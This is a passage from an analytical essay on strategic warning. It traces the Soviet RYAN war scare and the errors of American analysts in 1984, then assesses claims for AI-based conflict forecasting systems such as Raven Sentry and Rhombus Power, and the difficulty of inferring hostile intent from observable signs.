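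Andropov then personally pressed the programme forward. He gave a special KGB institute until November 1981 to define the task and write the first requirements, although its staff asked for more time. Some field officers thought the haste led to badly conceived requirements. When Czechoslovak intelligence did less than he wanted, he went to Prague to say he was disappointed. The Czechoslovak interior minister afterwards told his own Politburo that an American surprise attack would come sooner or later.

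People who might have objected had little effect. None of the London officers who worked on RYAN believed an attack was near, and two of them told the head of the residency that Moscow was mistaken, but the residency kept sending alarming reports. Soviet academic specialists on the United States took a bleaker view from early 1983. The Board thought this was probably because they realised they were out of step with officials. About a year later Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, signed an unprecedented cable forbidding ambassadors to obstruct the work of the KGB and GRU. Those who kept quiet probably did so partly out of fear and partly to protect their careers.

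The timing of the recovery may be the best argument that the computer was incidental. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45, only five points above the critical threshold. If leaders took their fear from the score, that year should have been among the most frightening, but the KGB's sense of urgency faded from the middle of the year. Andropov had died in February, Moscow agreed in November to resume the arms talks he had broken off, and the military leadership lost two of its most suspicious members by the end of the year. The Board thought the most important reason for the change was probably that the expected attack had not come.

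Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, dismissed RYAN as "window dressing" and, as Fischer notes in his commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, called it "an atavism of the Cold War". Residencies had to report even when they had nothing new, which fits his description. If he was right, RYAN's machinery hardly mattered, but officers can't have frightened their leaders with it either. People who blame the institution therefore can't rest their whole case on him.

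Andropov's belief came before the collection order, so field reports did not start the fear. But the KGB had reportedly been using the model since 1979, before Kryuchkov's speech, so the monthly scores could have contributed to it.

### American analysts without such a model

In 1984 American analysts had to judge whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack. Even without a computer program to score the question, they reached a firm conclusion on thin evidence.

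Representatives of the intelligence agencies discussed the matter in April. According to the National Intelligence Council's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* (1984), the chairman offered four explanations for a run of unusual Soviet military activity:

- Each activity had its own separate purpose.
- Moscow had stepped up its activity to intimidate.
- Moscow wanted the United States to get used to high levels of activity before a surprise move.
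- The Politburo had lost some control over the military.

He did not include fear of an American attack. Most participants at the meeting thought Soviet talk of war was "almost entirely manipulative". One disagreed strongly, saying that earlier Soviet war scares had been sincere even when mistaken, and that American rhetoric and exercises had now alarmed the leadership again.

In May the agencies issued a joint estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984). Meyer (1984), the council's vice-chairman, told the Pentagon in a covering note that it was their first joint product on the subject. In it the analysts firmly dismissed any Soviet fear of imminent conflict, but further on they conceded that a real worry about attack was "conceivable". They were confident about Soviet leaders' fears even though they listed those leaders'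 state of mind first among three things they knew too little about. The other two were the effect of political differences on military operations and the Soviet reading of American exercises.

### How the error arose

The analysts' main evidence was that Soviet forces had not gone on general alert. But the Board pointed out that American intelligence had not seen such an alert since the Second World War. A frightened leadership might also have avoided one so as not to provoke the attack it feared. The absence of a general alert was therefore weak evidence, because it was nearly as likely if Soviet leaders were afraid as if they were not. Analysts also seem to have assumed that Soviet units they had no intelligence on had not raised their readiness.

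The analysts explained the Soviet activities one at a time, and judged that each had a purpose "sufficient to explain it". This method can go wrong even if every explanation is plausible. Suppose ten independent signs are each 1.5 times as likely if Soviet leaders are afraid. Each sign is weak evidence alone, but together they multiply the odds that the leaders are afraid by about 58. The real signs were not fully independent, since one training programme could account for several of them, so the true figure would have been lower. The analysts would still have had to consider the signs together to work that out.

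Mirror-imaging played a part too. Robert McFarlane, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, told the Board he had found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. He was right about American intentions, but Soviet leaders didn't know them as he did.

The analysts may nevertheless have been right that Soviet leaders did not think war was imminent. They accepted that Moscow was worried about the longer term, and there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack even during Able Archer 83. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* recounts that Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis at the time, later concluded that the Soviets had not been "crying wolf", but a leader can be sincerely worried without expecting war soon. The Board thought the analysts' conclusion was wrong, but it allowed that reasonable people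 could disagree and mostly criticised how the analysts had reached it.

### Who disagreed, and what changed by 1988

The British Foreign Office had been sure since March that something was wrong. When the British ambassador raised the matter in Washington, a State Department intelligence officer prepared a sceptical briefing meant, in his words, to "discourage the British". Some American officials suspected that London only wanted Reagan to tone down his rhetoric and delay the new missiles.

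In June William Casey, the CIA director, sent Reagan a different assessment by his warning staff, who had found that the Soviet Union was converting tractor plants to make tanks, delaying troop rotations and keeping army trucks out of the harvest. Casey argued that Soviet concern was more believable because these measures were expensive. Unlike a speech about war, keeping trucks out of the harvest could mean losing grain. His argument was sound but limited, because a government planning a long arms race or an attack of its own might have taken the same measures.

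Reagan called the events "really scary". McFarlane was less convinced and asked for a new estimate of the political or military challenges that Moscow might pose over the next six months. In August the analysts responded by naming possible Soviet attempts to influence the American election as a "central concern". McFarlane had told them what sort of answer to look for, as the KGB had done with its questions about blood banks. The analysts also repeated their May judgement in nearly the same words.

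The national intelligence officer for warning, a senior official responsible for alerting the government to threats, had objected that the August draft was too categorical for such an important matter. Under the rules he could not comment in the estimate itself, so he sent its drafter a memorandum. The Board found that disputes between warning officers and regional specialists were often not resolved in the warning officers' favour. Many warning officers were military officers on two-year postings who were not trained Soviet experts.

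The agencies then left the subject alone until Gordievsky escaped to Britain in July 1985. That month other analysts, who were studying Soviet deception, concluded that Moscow had probably not meant its secret intelligence orders to leak. This weakened the propaganda explanation, because propaganda has to reach its audience to work. In February 1988, after the reports on the VRYAN model had arrived in 1987, the agencies accepted that some Soviet leaders had seen an increased threat of war, and that the RYAN requirements came from "high-level political concern".

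The revision reached few people. In December 1988 a more widely read estimate repeated the old doubts. Three months later the National Intelligence Council told the CIA director that the estimates of 1984 and 1988 had reached the same broad conclusions, a claim that plainly puzzled the Board.

The agencies had been told about this weakness before they wrote any of these estimates. In December 1983 a panel reviewing past intelligence failures for Casey criticised an "addiction to single-outcome forecasting" and a reluctance to revise early judgements. American analysts therefore became fixed in a belief without a computer. But they erred by being too calm, so their case does not rule out that the Soviet model helped create fear.

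### A probability and a cost for each explanation

The Board wanted analysts to stop choosing a single answer and to set out every major explanation in full. Each explanation would get two weights, one for its probability and one for the harm to the United States if it were wrongly rejected. The Board proposed three explanations for the Soviet case. The figures here are invented.

| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × cost |
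|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda against American missiles | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A power struggle in the Kremlin | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Genuine fear of an American first strike | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |

Genuine fear is the least likely explanation, but it matters most because ignoring it could help to start a war. It would still rank first if its probability were only 1 percent. The result of 20 means that a president should take precautions against the possibility of Soviet fear even while he believes the propaganda explanation, though it doesn't make that fear any more likely. The precautions could have been small, such as changing a provocative exercise or telling officers like General Perroots what unusual Soviet behaviour might mean.

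The same weighting could have made a Soviet planner more fearful. Suppose he thought there was only a 1 percent chance that the Americans were planning a first strike, but rated the harm from ignoring that possibility at 10,000. Multiplying the two gives 100. If he saw a 99 percent chance that the Americans were bluffing, and rated the harm from ignoring that at 1, the product is only about 1. He would spend nearly all his time on the possibility of an attack. The KGB had reasoned in much this way when Lev Shapkin told the East Germans that it would deal with the most dangerous possibility first.

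The method therefore also requires an estimate of the harm from wrongly accepting an explanation. The Board considered this for the American side and judged that wrongly believing Soviet leaders were afraid was unlikely to have raised the risk of war. A Soviet planner who wrongly believed an attack was coming might have recommended a strike, which would have done at least as much harm as being attacked.

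### Remedies for institutions that use AI

The Board, writing in 1990, drew no lesson for AI, and neither do Schaefer and colleagues or the Wilson Center. Horowitz and colleagues come closer, since they blame officers for reporting what leaders already believed, but they are more concerned with how far people trust machines. Applying the institutional argument to AI goes beyond what these writers argue.

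One remedy is to protect dissent. In 1984 the British, Casey's warning staff and the officer for warning all disagreed with the majority, but the August judgement barely changed, so permission to object is evidently not enough. If an analyst thinks an AI system has mistaken an exercise for an attack, the objection should appear beside the system's estimate, and whoever is responsible for the estimate should have to answer it. The Board, however, did not ask for more dissent, because it feared that estimates would become the work of a "governmental debating society".

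Independent review also has a mixed record. Outside readers reportedly reviewed both 1984 estimates, but the overconfident wording remained. The Board's own review was much more thorough, but it came about six years later and drew on a defector's evidence. Reviewers of an AI system would need access, before a crisis, to its training data, its instructions and the questions analysts had asked it.

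Another remedy, suggested by the KGB's organisation, is to separate the people who order collection from those who judge the results. According to Fischer, the division created in 1984 collected and assessed indicators and also told other departments what to collect. Officers who had asked for news of blood donors could therefore decide how much that news mattered. With an AI system, one office could choose what it looks for, while another set the warning threshold and tested it on data from ordinary weeks. The two offices would still have to share what they know. The FBI noticed that Soviet agents were seeking more American military plans from 1982, but this information never reached the analysts trying to work out what Moscow feared.

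### The reply that a model can entrench a belief

People who worry about the software can accept most of this history and still argue that a model makes an institution's mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the CIA had trained a language model on American assessments from 1981 to 1984. The model would have learned to classify Soviet talk of war as propaganda, and would probably have classified the next speech the same way. An analyst who consulted it might have taken its answer as a second opinion, even though the model had learned it from assessments that he and his colleagues wrote.

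Institutions can keep relying on an old premise without software. A 1987 estimate reused phrases from 1984, and the KGB was still producing RYAN reports in 1989. But people retire, die or lose their jobs, and Soviet policy softened as some of the most suspicious leaders left. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them. Andropov's successors could have replaced every officer in the RYAN division and still received a monthly score based on the old premise about American superiority.

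## The view that AI can warn earlier and more accurately

The KGB's specialists set the VRYAN model's weights by judgement and had no past attacks to test them on. Advocates of AI in strategic warning think newer methods can do better. Software can now estimate weights from thousands of past events and process far more material than 200 KGB employees could have entered. The best evidence for this view comes from local attacks and civil wars, which happen often enough for someone to count a model's correct and incorrect forecasts.

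### From weighted lists to language models

A weighted list such as the VRYAN model improves with experience only if people revise its weights. American researchers later began to estimate the weights from past events instead. The best-known project was the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2007. Its software turned news stories into short coded records of who did what to whom, and when. A report that a foreign minister had accused a neighbouring country of sheltering rebels would become a record of the accusing government, the act of accusing, the accused government and the date. Researchers then fitted statistical models to these records, other facts such as each country's form of government, and the crises that had followed. The models estimated the probability of rebellion, insurgency, ethnic or religious violence, a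 domestic political crisis and an international crisis.

In a simple model of this kind, each sign multiplies the odds of a crisis, much as in Bayes' rule. Suppose rebellions begin in 2 percent of months, which is odds of 1 to 49. If the odds have tripled in the past after months in which hostile reports doubled, the model would give odds of 3 to 49, or about 6 percent. Researchers can also test the model on a few years of data held back for that purpose, which the KGB could not have done with its score. But the method depends on news reports, which contain little about an attack that a government prepares in secret.

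Conflict Forecast, an academic project, statistically analyses the subjects of news stories instead of coded events. *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (Tollast, 2023) explains that the project's software sorts six million articles from the past 40 years into economic and security categories and looks for patterns that came before wars. The software showed a surge in Russian discussion of conflict several months before Russia seized Crimea in 2014. It showed another in April 2023, which one of the researchers later said might have signalled the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in June. That surge could equally have reflected the Ukrainian offensive widely expected that spring.

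According to Conflict Forecast, about 90 percent of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one in the same country. A model can therefore do well overall by predicting conflict in countries that have recently been at war. Researchers call predicting a new war in a peaceful country the "hard problem", and this would include predicting an attack by one long-established nuclear power on another.

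Another technique needs no record of past crises. Software calculates what is normal at one place from weeks or months of satellite images or intercepted signals, then issues an alert when activity passes a set limit. Suppose a car park at a missile base usually holds 200 cars, with a standard deviation (a measure of variation) of 20. A count of 270 is 3.5 standard deviations above normal and would trigger most alarms. If the standard deviation were 60, the same count would be only about 1.2 above normal, too little to trigger most alarms. Continuous monitoring measures this variation, which makes it an improvement on the KGB's single survey of London's blood banks, but an alert still shows only that something has changed.

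Developers train language models, the software behind chatbots, to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. The models can then summarise reports, answer questions about them or write an assessment. Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, suggests in a product sheet that customers ask its AI "what Russia is likely to do in Ukraine over the next 3 months". A language model can use an odd detail in a speech that no coding scheme covers. But its answers are harder to check unless the user asks for a probability and a date. If it writes that Russia is likely to keep up the pressure, almost anything Russia does will seem to confirm the answer.

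The same models can imitate people. In January 2025 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. An analyst could ask a simulated leader how he would respond to different sanctions, and might notice a reaction the analyst hadn't considered. But the simulation can draw only on what the leader has said and done and on what intelligence services know about him. If he has secretly decided to go to war, the chatbot has no information about that decision unless intelligence services have learned of it.

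### More data and more time

General Glen VanHerck made an unusually full official case for AI warning at a press briefing in July 2021. At the time, he led both US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches the air approaches to the continent. In the transcript, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), he argues that the United States already collects the data it needs but analyses it too late. For example, he said that about 98 percent of the data from NORAD's northern radars had gone unanalysed until a program called Pathfinder began to assess all of it. Those radars detect aircraft already in flight, so Pathfinder improves tactical warning. He argued that satellite images and other data that could give much earlier warning are neglected in the same way.

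His main point was how much earlier AI could give warning. "I'm talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days," he said. Days of notice would create what he called "decision space", in which a commander could move forces, send public messages or offer the president ways to deter the attack. Someone could also simply make a phone call. In an interview with Breaking Defense, he presented AI as a way to avoid war as well as to win one.

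At the briefing, a reporter asked whether such a system might become a self-fulfilling prophecy if its users were already worried about an adversary's intentions. VanHerck answered that humans would still make all the decisions and that earlier information would have the opposite effect, because commanders who learn things late may be forced to escalate. Leaving every decision to humans, as the KGB also did, does not address the reporter's worry about those humans' assumptions, and neither does getting information earlier.

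General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, told Tollast that all military preparation takes time, so the sooner leaders have indicators they can trust, the sooner they can ask whether to act. He added that clear data puts leaders in a harder position because "they can't dodge it". He also expects AI to help analysts reduce their biases. Henry Wilkinson, the chief intelligence officer of a risk consultancy, agreed and cited the Arab uprisings that began in 2010. Many experts on the Middle East did not foresee how the revolts would spread, and he thought a data-driven diagnosis would probably have been more objective.

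McChrystal's most persuasive example uses data with no obvious military use. His staff in Afghanistan tracked Taliban activity in the south partly through the price of fruit. Afghan farmers sent grapes and pomegranates to Pakistan for refrigeration and then brought them back, and each bribe taken at a checkpoint along the road raised the market price. Software that searched thousands of such data series might find other indicators that no analyst would have guessed. McChrystal has experience of the problem, but he also has an interest in the argument because he advises Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company that sells this kind of software.

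Advocates sometimes promise both more time and faster decisions. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reports VanHerck's statement that AI had in some instances cut a commander's decision cycle from days to minutes. A president who learns of a threat five days early has five more days to think about it, but that benefit disappears if the staff has become used to settling such matters within hours.

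### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

VanHerck based his claims on the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series that his commands ran with others in the US military. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) dates the third experiment to 8–15 July 2021. All 11 US combatant commands took part. In the scenario, an unnamed "peer competitor" threatened supply routes such as the Panama Canal.

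VanHerck illustrated the warning with an indicator similar to those the KGB had used. The software learned the average number of cars in a car park and triggered an alert when the number changed. The alert prompted analysts to point another sensor, such as an imaging satellite, at the place, but did not indicate that an attack was coming. In the last stage of the experiment, according to Air University, participants used a tool called Matchmaker to generate options for deterring a crisis or defending against an attack.

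The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared the idea to the science fiction film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. VanHerck, however, doubted that the experiment contained any new technology, since Amazon and Google had long pooled data in the same way, and thought the military could field the software "tomorrow".

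Much of the experiment is classified, and VanHerck gave no figures for its accuracy. He said his staff had been monitoring sites in this way for more than a year, but did not say how many alerts they had received or how many had mattered. Detecting a change in a car park days earlier does not necessarily give a commander days more notice of an attack. The experiment also does not show that the tools were in general use. FedScoop's *Northern Command* reports that the head of the two commands warned they did not have enough AI.

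### Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

Raven Sentry is the best publicly documented American system of this kind. American intelligence officers built it in 2019 and 2020 with engineers from Silicon Valley (Spahr 2024, *Raven Sentry*). American forces were leaving Afghanistan, taking their surveillance aircraft and informants' handlers with them, and the officers wanted software to make up for part of the loss. The system's only task was to predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres, preferably at least 48 hours ahead.

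The team used only unclassified material, so that the engineers, who had no security clearances, could work with it and the Afghans could see the results. They first found past attacks in press databases. For each attack, analysts looked for signs in the preceding several weeks at places the insurgents were known to use, such as mosques, meeting places and infiltration routes. They found these signs in commercial satellite images and, less reliably, in social media. Insurgents were still attacking some of the same places at the same time of year as they had in the 1980s, when they were fighting the Soviet army.

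The analysts then added conditions that made an attack more or less likely. Attacks were more common when the temperature was above 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 Celsius), when less than 30 percent of the moon was lit and when it was not raining. The estimated risk usually crossed the warning threshold only when several unusual events also occurred, such as markets closing early or movement along an old infiltration route. The finished system monitored 17 commercial sources of geographical data, along with news and other public reports.

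A warning gave a place and a time period, often with a casualty estimate. In Spahr's example, the system predicted an attack on the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July, with 41 deaths and a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 55. Analysts compared each warning with other intelligence before anyone acted on it.

The 70 percent accuracy figure is hard to interpret because Spahr does not say how the project's own analysts arrived at it in October 2020. It may mean that 70 percent of warnings were followed by an attack, or that the system warned of 70 percent of attacks, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The length of the warning period also matters, since an attack on a frequently attacked government centre is easier to predict within a 12-day period than on a single night.

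Spahr also reports that in testing the system responded to more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, usually with more than 48 hours' notice. This is good evidence that the system could detect real preparations. But he gives no count of false alarms, and he compares the system's tuning to that of a cancer screening test, which accepts some false positives to miss fewer cases. He took part in the project as a senior intelligence staff officer in Kabul, but left that post in July 2020, three months before the analysts settled on their figure.

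These limits don't make Raven Sentry a failure, because analysts used its warnings only to decide where to look more closely. But the war ended in August 2021, after the system had been running full-time for about ten months, so nobody found out how well it would have worked once the Taliban noticed it and changed their habits.

### Rhombus Power's claims

Rhombus Power makes the strongest public claims for AI warning. The company says its software forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80 percent certainty. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that the company made the forecast for an unnamed US government client, using more than 5,000 streams of public data in 250 languages, including news, satellite images and data from the internet.

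Anshu Roy, the company's chief executive, told Tollast that in late 2021 the software detected unusual activity at several strategically important places in Russia. It then identified the important people there and analysed what they were buying, down to local business transactions near Russian bases. He said these were the kind of purchases people make "when you're preparing for the long haul". His account is more specific than most companies give, and the method is plausible because an army that expects to spend the winter in tents has to buy a lot of supplies.

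Nobody appears to have publicly checked the forecast. Neither Bajak nor Tollast reports that anyone outside the company has seen the dated prediction or the other predictions Rhombus made for the same client. A single correct forecast also can't show that 80 percent was the right figure, since a forecast of 55 percent or 99 percent would have been right as well. Rhombus would have had little reason to publicise a predicted invasion that never happened.

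The invasion is also an easier test than it sounds. Russia had done little to hide its build-up along the border, which The Intercept (2022) reported was much easier for American intelligence to monitor than Vladimir Putin's intentions. If Rhombus made its forecast in October, it was early, but by December 2021 American officials were telling reporters about Russian plans for an offensive early in the new year.

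The company's other figure is for a Rhombus product called Ambient. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Ambient made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 of them, or 78 percent, were accurate. The magazine does not say who judged the predictions, what they were about or how precise they had to be. Ambient made about 88 predictions a day, so most of them can't have concerned the outbreak of a war. A correct prediction that a ship will leave port on Tuesday would count as much as a correct prediction of an invasion. Without a breakdown, the figure shows almost nothing about how well Ambient predicts the rare events that strategic warning is for.

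McChrystal has written that the amount of data Rhombus analyses helps it to predict an opponent's next card "with previously unimaginable confidence". The public evidence can't support that confidence without a published record of forecasts, with their dates, probabilities and outcomes. The US government may have such a record. The Air Force has given Rhombus a $200 million contract for a platform to support strategic decisions, which suggests that some officials were impressed, though governments have also spent large sums on systems that did not work.

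The New Republic also repeats the company's claim that its analysis helped to calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan.

### What governments use and what they plan

The table separates job advertisements, contracts and working systems, which many reports of military AI treat as much the same thing. It covers only public information, and classified systems may be more advanced.

| Country | System or work | Task | Status |
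|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Osiris | Summarises public information and answers analysts' questions | In use by May 2024 |
| United States | AI tools in the war on Iran | Combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes | Used in combat by 2026 |
| United States | CIA chatbot of foreign leaders | Simulates a leader's answers | Developed by January 2025, according to the press |
| United States | Raven Sentry | Warned of insurgent attacks | Ended in 2021 |
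| United States | Third Global Information Dominance Experiment | Detected unusual activity and suggested responses | Experiment in 2021 |
| United States | Rhombus Power's platform | Supports strategic decisions | Air Force contract |
| United States | AI at Strategic Command | Supports command and control and nuclear deterrence | Job notices |
| Russia | AI for early warning, command and missile defence | Various | In development before 2023 |
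| China | Recognition of an aircraft's intent | Classifies what an aircraft is about to do | Published research |

The American intelligence agencies have gone furthest with language models. According to Bajak, thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system, by the spring of 2024. It wrote summaries with notes on its sources and let analysts ask further questions. The CIA had also used older software to alert analysts outside working hours. Because the news itself was secret, an alert sent over an open line could only call them in. Both systems help with strategic warning by making it less likely that an important report sits unread over a weekend, but an analyst still makes the forecast.

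Intelligence officials sounded more cautious than the contractors. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said generative AI was best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but also of making things up. He would not say whether the agency used it for anything important on its classified networks. Linda Weissgold, a former head of CIA analysis, thought its best use would be war-gaming, which is close to what the chatbot of foreign leaders does. She doubted that a president would ever accept a warning if the only explanation was that "the black box just told me so". Some of the enthusiasm does come from inside the intelligence world. *Integrating GenAI Strategic Foresight* (2024), a paper from the National Intelligence University, proposes a "fundamental upgrade" of strategic analysis.

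Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and put together strike plans. This shows that commanders will rely on such tools when the stakes are high, but not that the tools can predict an attack, because the Americans had already decided to fight and needed to locate targets.

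US Strategic Command, which operates the American nuclear arsenal, is the most obvious customer for AI that warns of a nuclear attack. The New Republic found several job notices connected with the command. General Dynamics wanted an engineer to simplify command and control with AI, Lockheed Martin wanted a researcher to work at the command's Nebraska headquarters on AI for the nuclear deterrence mission, and a firm called DEFCON AI wanted an expert to help it simulate strategic decisions. The magazine concludes from these notices that AI is increasingly part of nuclear command and control, but they are better evidence of what contractors hope to build. None of them, as the magazine describes them, mentions software to predict an adversary's decision to attack.

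American officers often promise to keep a human in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that promise still allows extensive use of AI in warning. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions of the American command and control system, and "situation monitoring" is separate from "decision-making". A president could therefore make every nuclear decision personally while relying on a machine's estimate of what the other side was about to do.

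There is some evidence that the United States wants such estimates. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) examined American, Russian and Chinese plans. They thought the United States was likely to seek more warning time before an attack by collecting and analysing intelligence faster. They thought it was also likely to seek better ways to find and destroy enemy nuclear forces, part of what the US military calls "left of launch", or stopping missiles before they are fired. These were judgements about the future, based on research done mostly between October 2021 and February 2022, before language models came into wide use.

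McDonnell and colleagues describe Russian work on AI for early warning, command systems, and air and missile defence. Russian planners were especially worried that American AI would help track their mobile missiles. They also seemed well aware of the hype around AI and the danger of an enemy attacking the software. Perimetr, Russia's best-known automated nuclear system, is designed to retaliate after an attack, so it does not provide strategic warning. McDonnell and colleagues give no example of a Russian system that estimates whether the United States intends to attack.

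Chinese engineers have published a good deal of research on "intent recognition", but the phrase usually means something narrower than it does in strategic warning. A typical system takes in an aircraft's speed, height, heading and radar activity and classifies what it is about to do, such as attack, scout or withdraw. Researchers generally train it on simulated flights labelled by experts. It may help an air defence crew with the next few minutes, but it could not determine whether Washington had decided on war. McDonnell and colleagues note that China's 2017 AI plan explicitly aims to move the technology quickly into national defence. Outsiders know too little to say how close China has come to building a strategic warning system that uses AI.

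## Whether hostile intent can be inferred from visible signs

A full car park can show that a headquarters is busy, but to warn of an attack, an analyst or a program also has to work out why.

### From actions to goals

The usual method is to list an adversary's possible goals and estimate how probable the observed actions would be under each. For example, an observer who sees a man walking towards a bus stop next to a bakery can learn almost nothing about which he is heading for, because he would take the same route to either. If he starts to run as a bus comes round the corner, he probably wants to catch it, because few people would run to a bakery.

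Suppose a state flies troops towards a border, orders radio silence and moves its headquarters. Each action has a probability of 0.9 if the state is preparing an attack and 0.8 if it is holding an exercise. The likelihood ratio for each is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the three together multiply the odds of an attack by about 1.4 (1.125³). An analyst who had put the chance of an attack at 1 percent should raise it to about 1.4 percent.

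Even that small rise depends on the signs being independent, but a single exercise plan would probably include all three, so the true ratio could be as low as about 1.1. NATO showed all three signs in the autumn of 1983 and had no plan to attack.

The state might also fear being attacked. It would then take much the same steps as an attacker, as this invented example shows.

| Possible goal | Probability before | Probability of all three actions | Probability after |
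|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 90% | 0.51 | 86% |
| Precaution against an attack | 9% | 0.73 | 12% |
| Attack | 1% | 0.73 | 1.4% |

The signs make an exercise slightly less likely, but about nine-tenths of the lost probability goes to precaution, which remains nine times as likely as attack.

An attacker can weaken the evidence further by copying an exercise. If it does only what it did in past exercises, every sign is equally likely under both goals and the ratio is 1. More signs of this kind would not help, because each one leaves the odds unchanged. But an army that intends to fight needs live ammunition, field hospitals and weeks of fuel, and it will fight badly if it leaves them behind to look harmless.

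### Why purpose is hard to see

Defensive and offensive preparations can look alike, a problem central to the work of the American political scientist Robert Jervis. A state that strengthens its defences can frighten a neighbour, which then arms in reply and seems to confirm the first state's fears. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. In January 2022, for example, some officers of Ukraine's military intelligence service rented safe houses around Kyiv and withdrew large amounts of cash under the guise of a training exercise. They were preparing for a Russian invasion, but a Russian observer who discovered the safe houses might have suspected a sabotage campaign.

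Jervis also pointed out that observers disagree about which behaviour goes with which intention. For example, an analyst who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens from trouble at home will count riots in the adversary's capital as a warning sign, while a colleague who doesn't believe this will ignore them. They would put different numbers in the third column of the table, and the method can't settle their disagreement unless there are enough past cases to check.

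Sometimes analysts have no decision to discover, because a government may prepare fully for war and then wait to see whether the likely consequences look acceptable. American analysts never established when Vladimir Putin decided to invade Ukraine, even after the invasion, though some thought the first half of 2020 most likely. In the spring of 2021, Russian troops massed near the Ukrainian border, Joe Biden telephoned Putin to propose a summit, and the Russian army announced that its exercises were over. An analyst who had predicted war that April would have looked wrong, even if Putin already intended to invade.

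States also lie about their intentions. Scholars of signalling therefore give more weight to actions that require a sacrifice a state with different intentions would be unwilling to make. William Casey reasoned this way in 1984 about the army trucks kept out of the Soviet harvest. This reasoning works less well against a bluff, because a threat is useful only if it looks real, so a bluffing state has good reason to make the same sacrifices.

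### Which signs leaders and analysts use

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist then at Princeton University, studied which signs people rely on in practice. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) covers three cases: American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency, the same views during Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. In each case she checked whether opinions of the adversary changed when a particular sign changed, and whether officials gave that sign as their reason.

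Two existing theories predict how observers judge an adversary's intentions. One is that they look at changes in the size of its armed forces. The other is that they look at costly behaviour, such as sending troops into a weaker country or signing an arms control treaty. But costly behaviour can give conflicting evidence of intent. The Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit strategic weapons in June 1979 and invaded Afghanistan that December.

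Yarhi-Milo found mixed support for both theories and strong support for her own, which she calls selective attention. Political leaders attended most to vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and to information that fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence services relied mainly on counts of weapons and forces, partly because they can collect and track these over time. The KGB's officers also tended to count what they could see.

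She also found that decision-makers in these periods gave little weight to whether an adversary's weapons were offensive or defensive. This counts against the idea that states can reassure each other by buying only defensive weapons. Some leaders did not revise their views even when the evidence was hard to fake. A hawk can always explain a friendly gesture as a trick or a sign of economic trouble.

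The study is a limited guide to strategic warning because Yarhi-Milo looked at long-term political aims, not preparations for an imminent attack, and did not ask whether the observers were right. She also studied only how democracies judged dictatorships, because the dictatorships' records were not good enough.

Yarhi-Milo's findings still suggest a problem for AI warning. An intelligence service's AI system will probably receive mostly the kind of data the service already collects, such as counts of aircraft and missiles. The leader meant to act on its estimate may care more about how the other president behaved in person, for example at a dinner. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo reports her view that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

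### The warning before the invasion of Ukraine

American and British intelligence correctly inferred Russia's intent before it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The CIA and MI6 sent their first alarming assessments to Kyiv at the end of October 2021, almost four months before the attack. The Guardian's *A war foretold* (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews, describes how the agencies worked out Russia's intent and why most of Europe doubted them. The Taipei Times reprinted it as *The Phone Call* (2026).

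The most obvious sign was the movement of tens of thousands of Russian troops close to the border, partly in view of commercial satellites. A British defence intelligence official said it was hard to explain the movements unless Russia meant to use the troops. But the French ambassador in Kyiv, Etienne de Poncins, said his side had all the same information about the troops and disagreed about "what was in Putin's head". French and German analysts thought Putin was bluffing to put pressure on Ukraine. Satellite images could not show who was right, because Putin would have needed the troops for a bluff as well.

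The Americans and British had also intercepted military communications. None mentioned an invasion, but some concerned actions that made little sense without one. Other reports described a programme to increase Russia's reserves, pro-Russian groups making preparations inside Ukraine, and possible operations west of the Dnipro, the river that divides the country. In January 2022 the Americans learned of plans to invade from several directions, land troops at an airport outside Kyiv and assassinate Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president. They also learned that Russian officials were drawing up lists of Ukrainians to intern or execute and of others who might run the country.

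The exact source of this information is not publicly known. Two of the people interviewed pointed to intercepts from the general staff directorate that drafts Russia's war plans. Former officials who spoke to The Intercept in March 2022 doubted that the Americans could read Putin's own communications. They thought it more likely that his orders had reached so many officials and officers that someone's messages revealed the plan.

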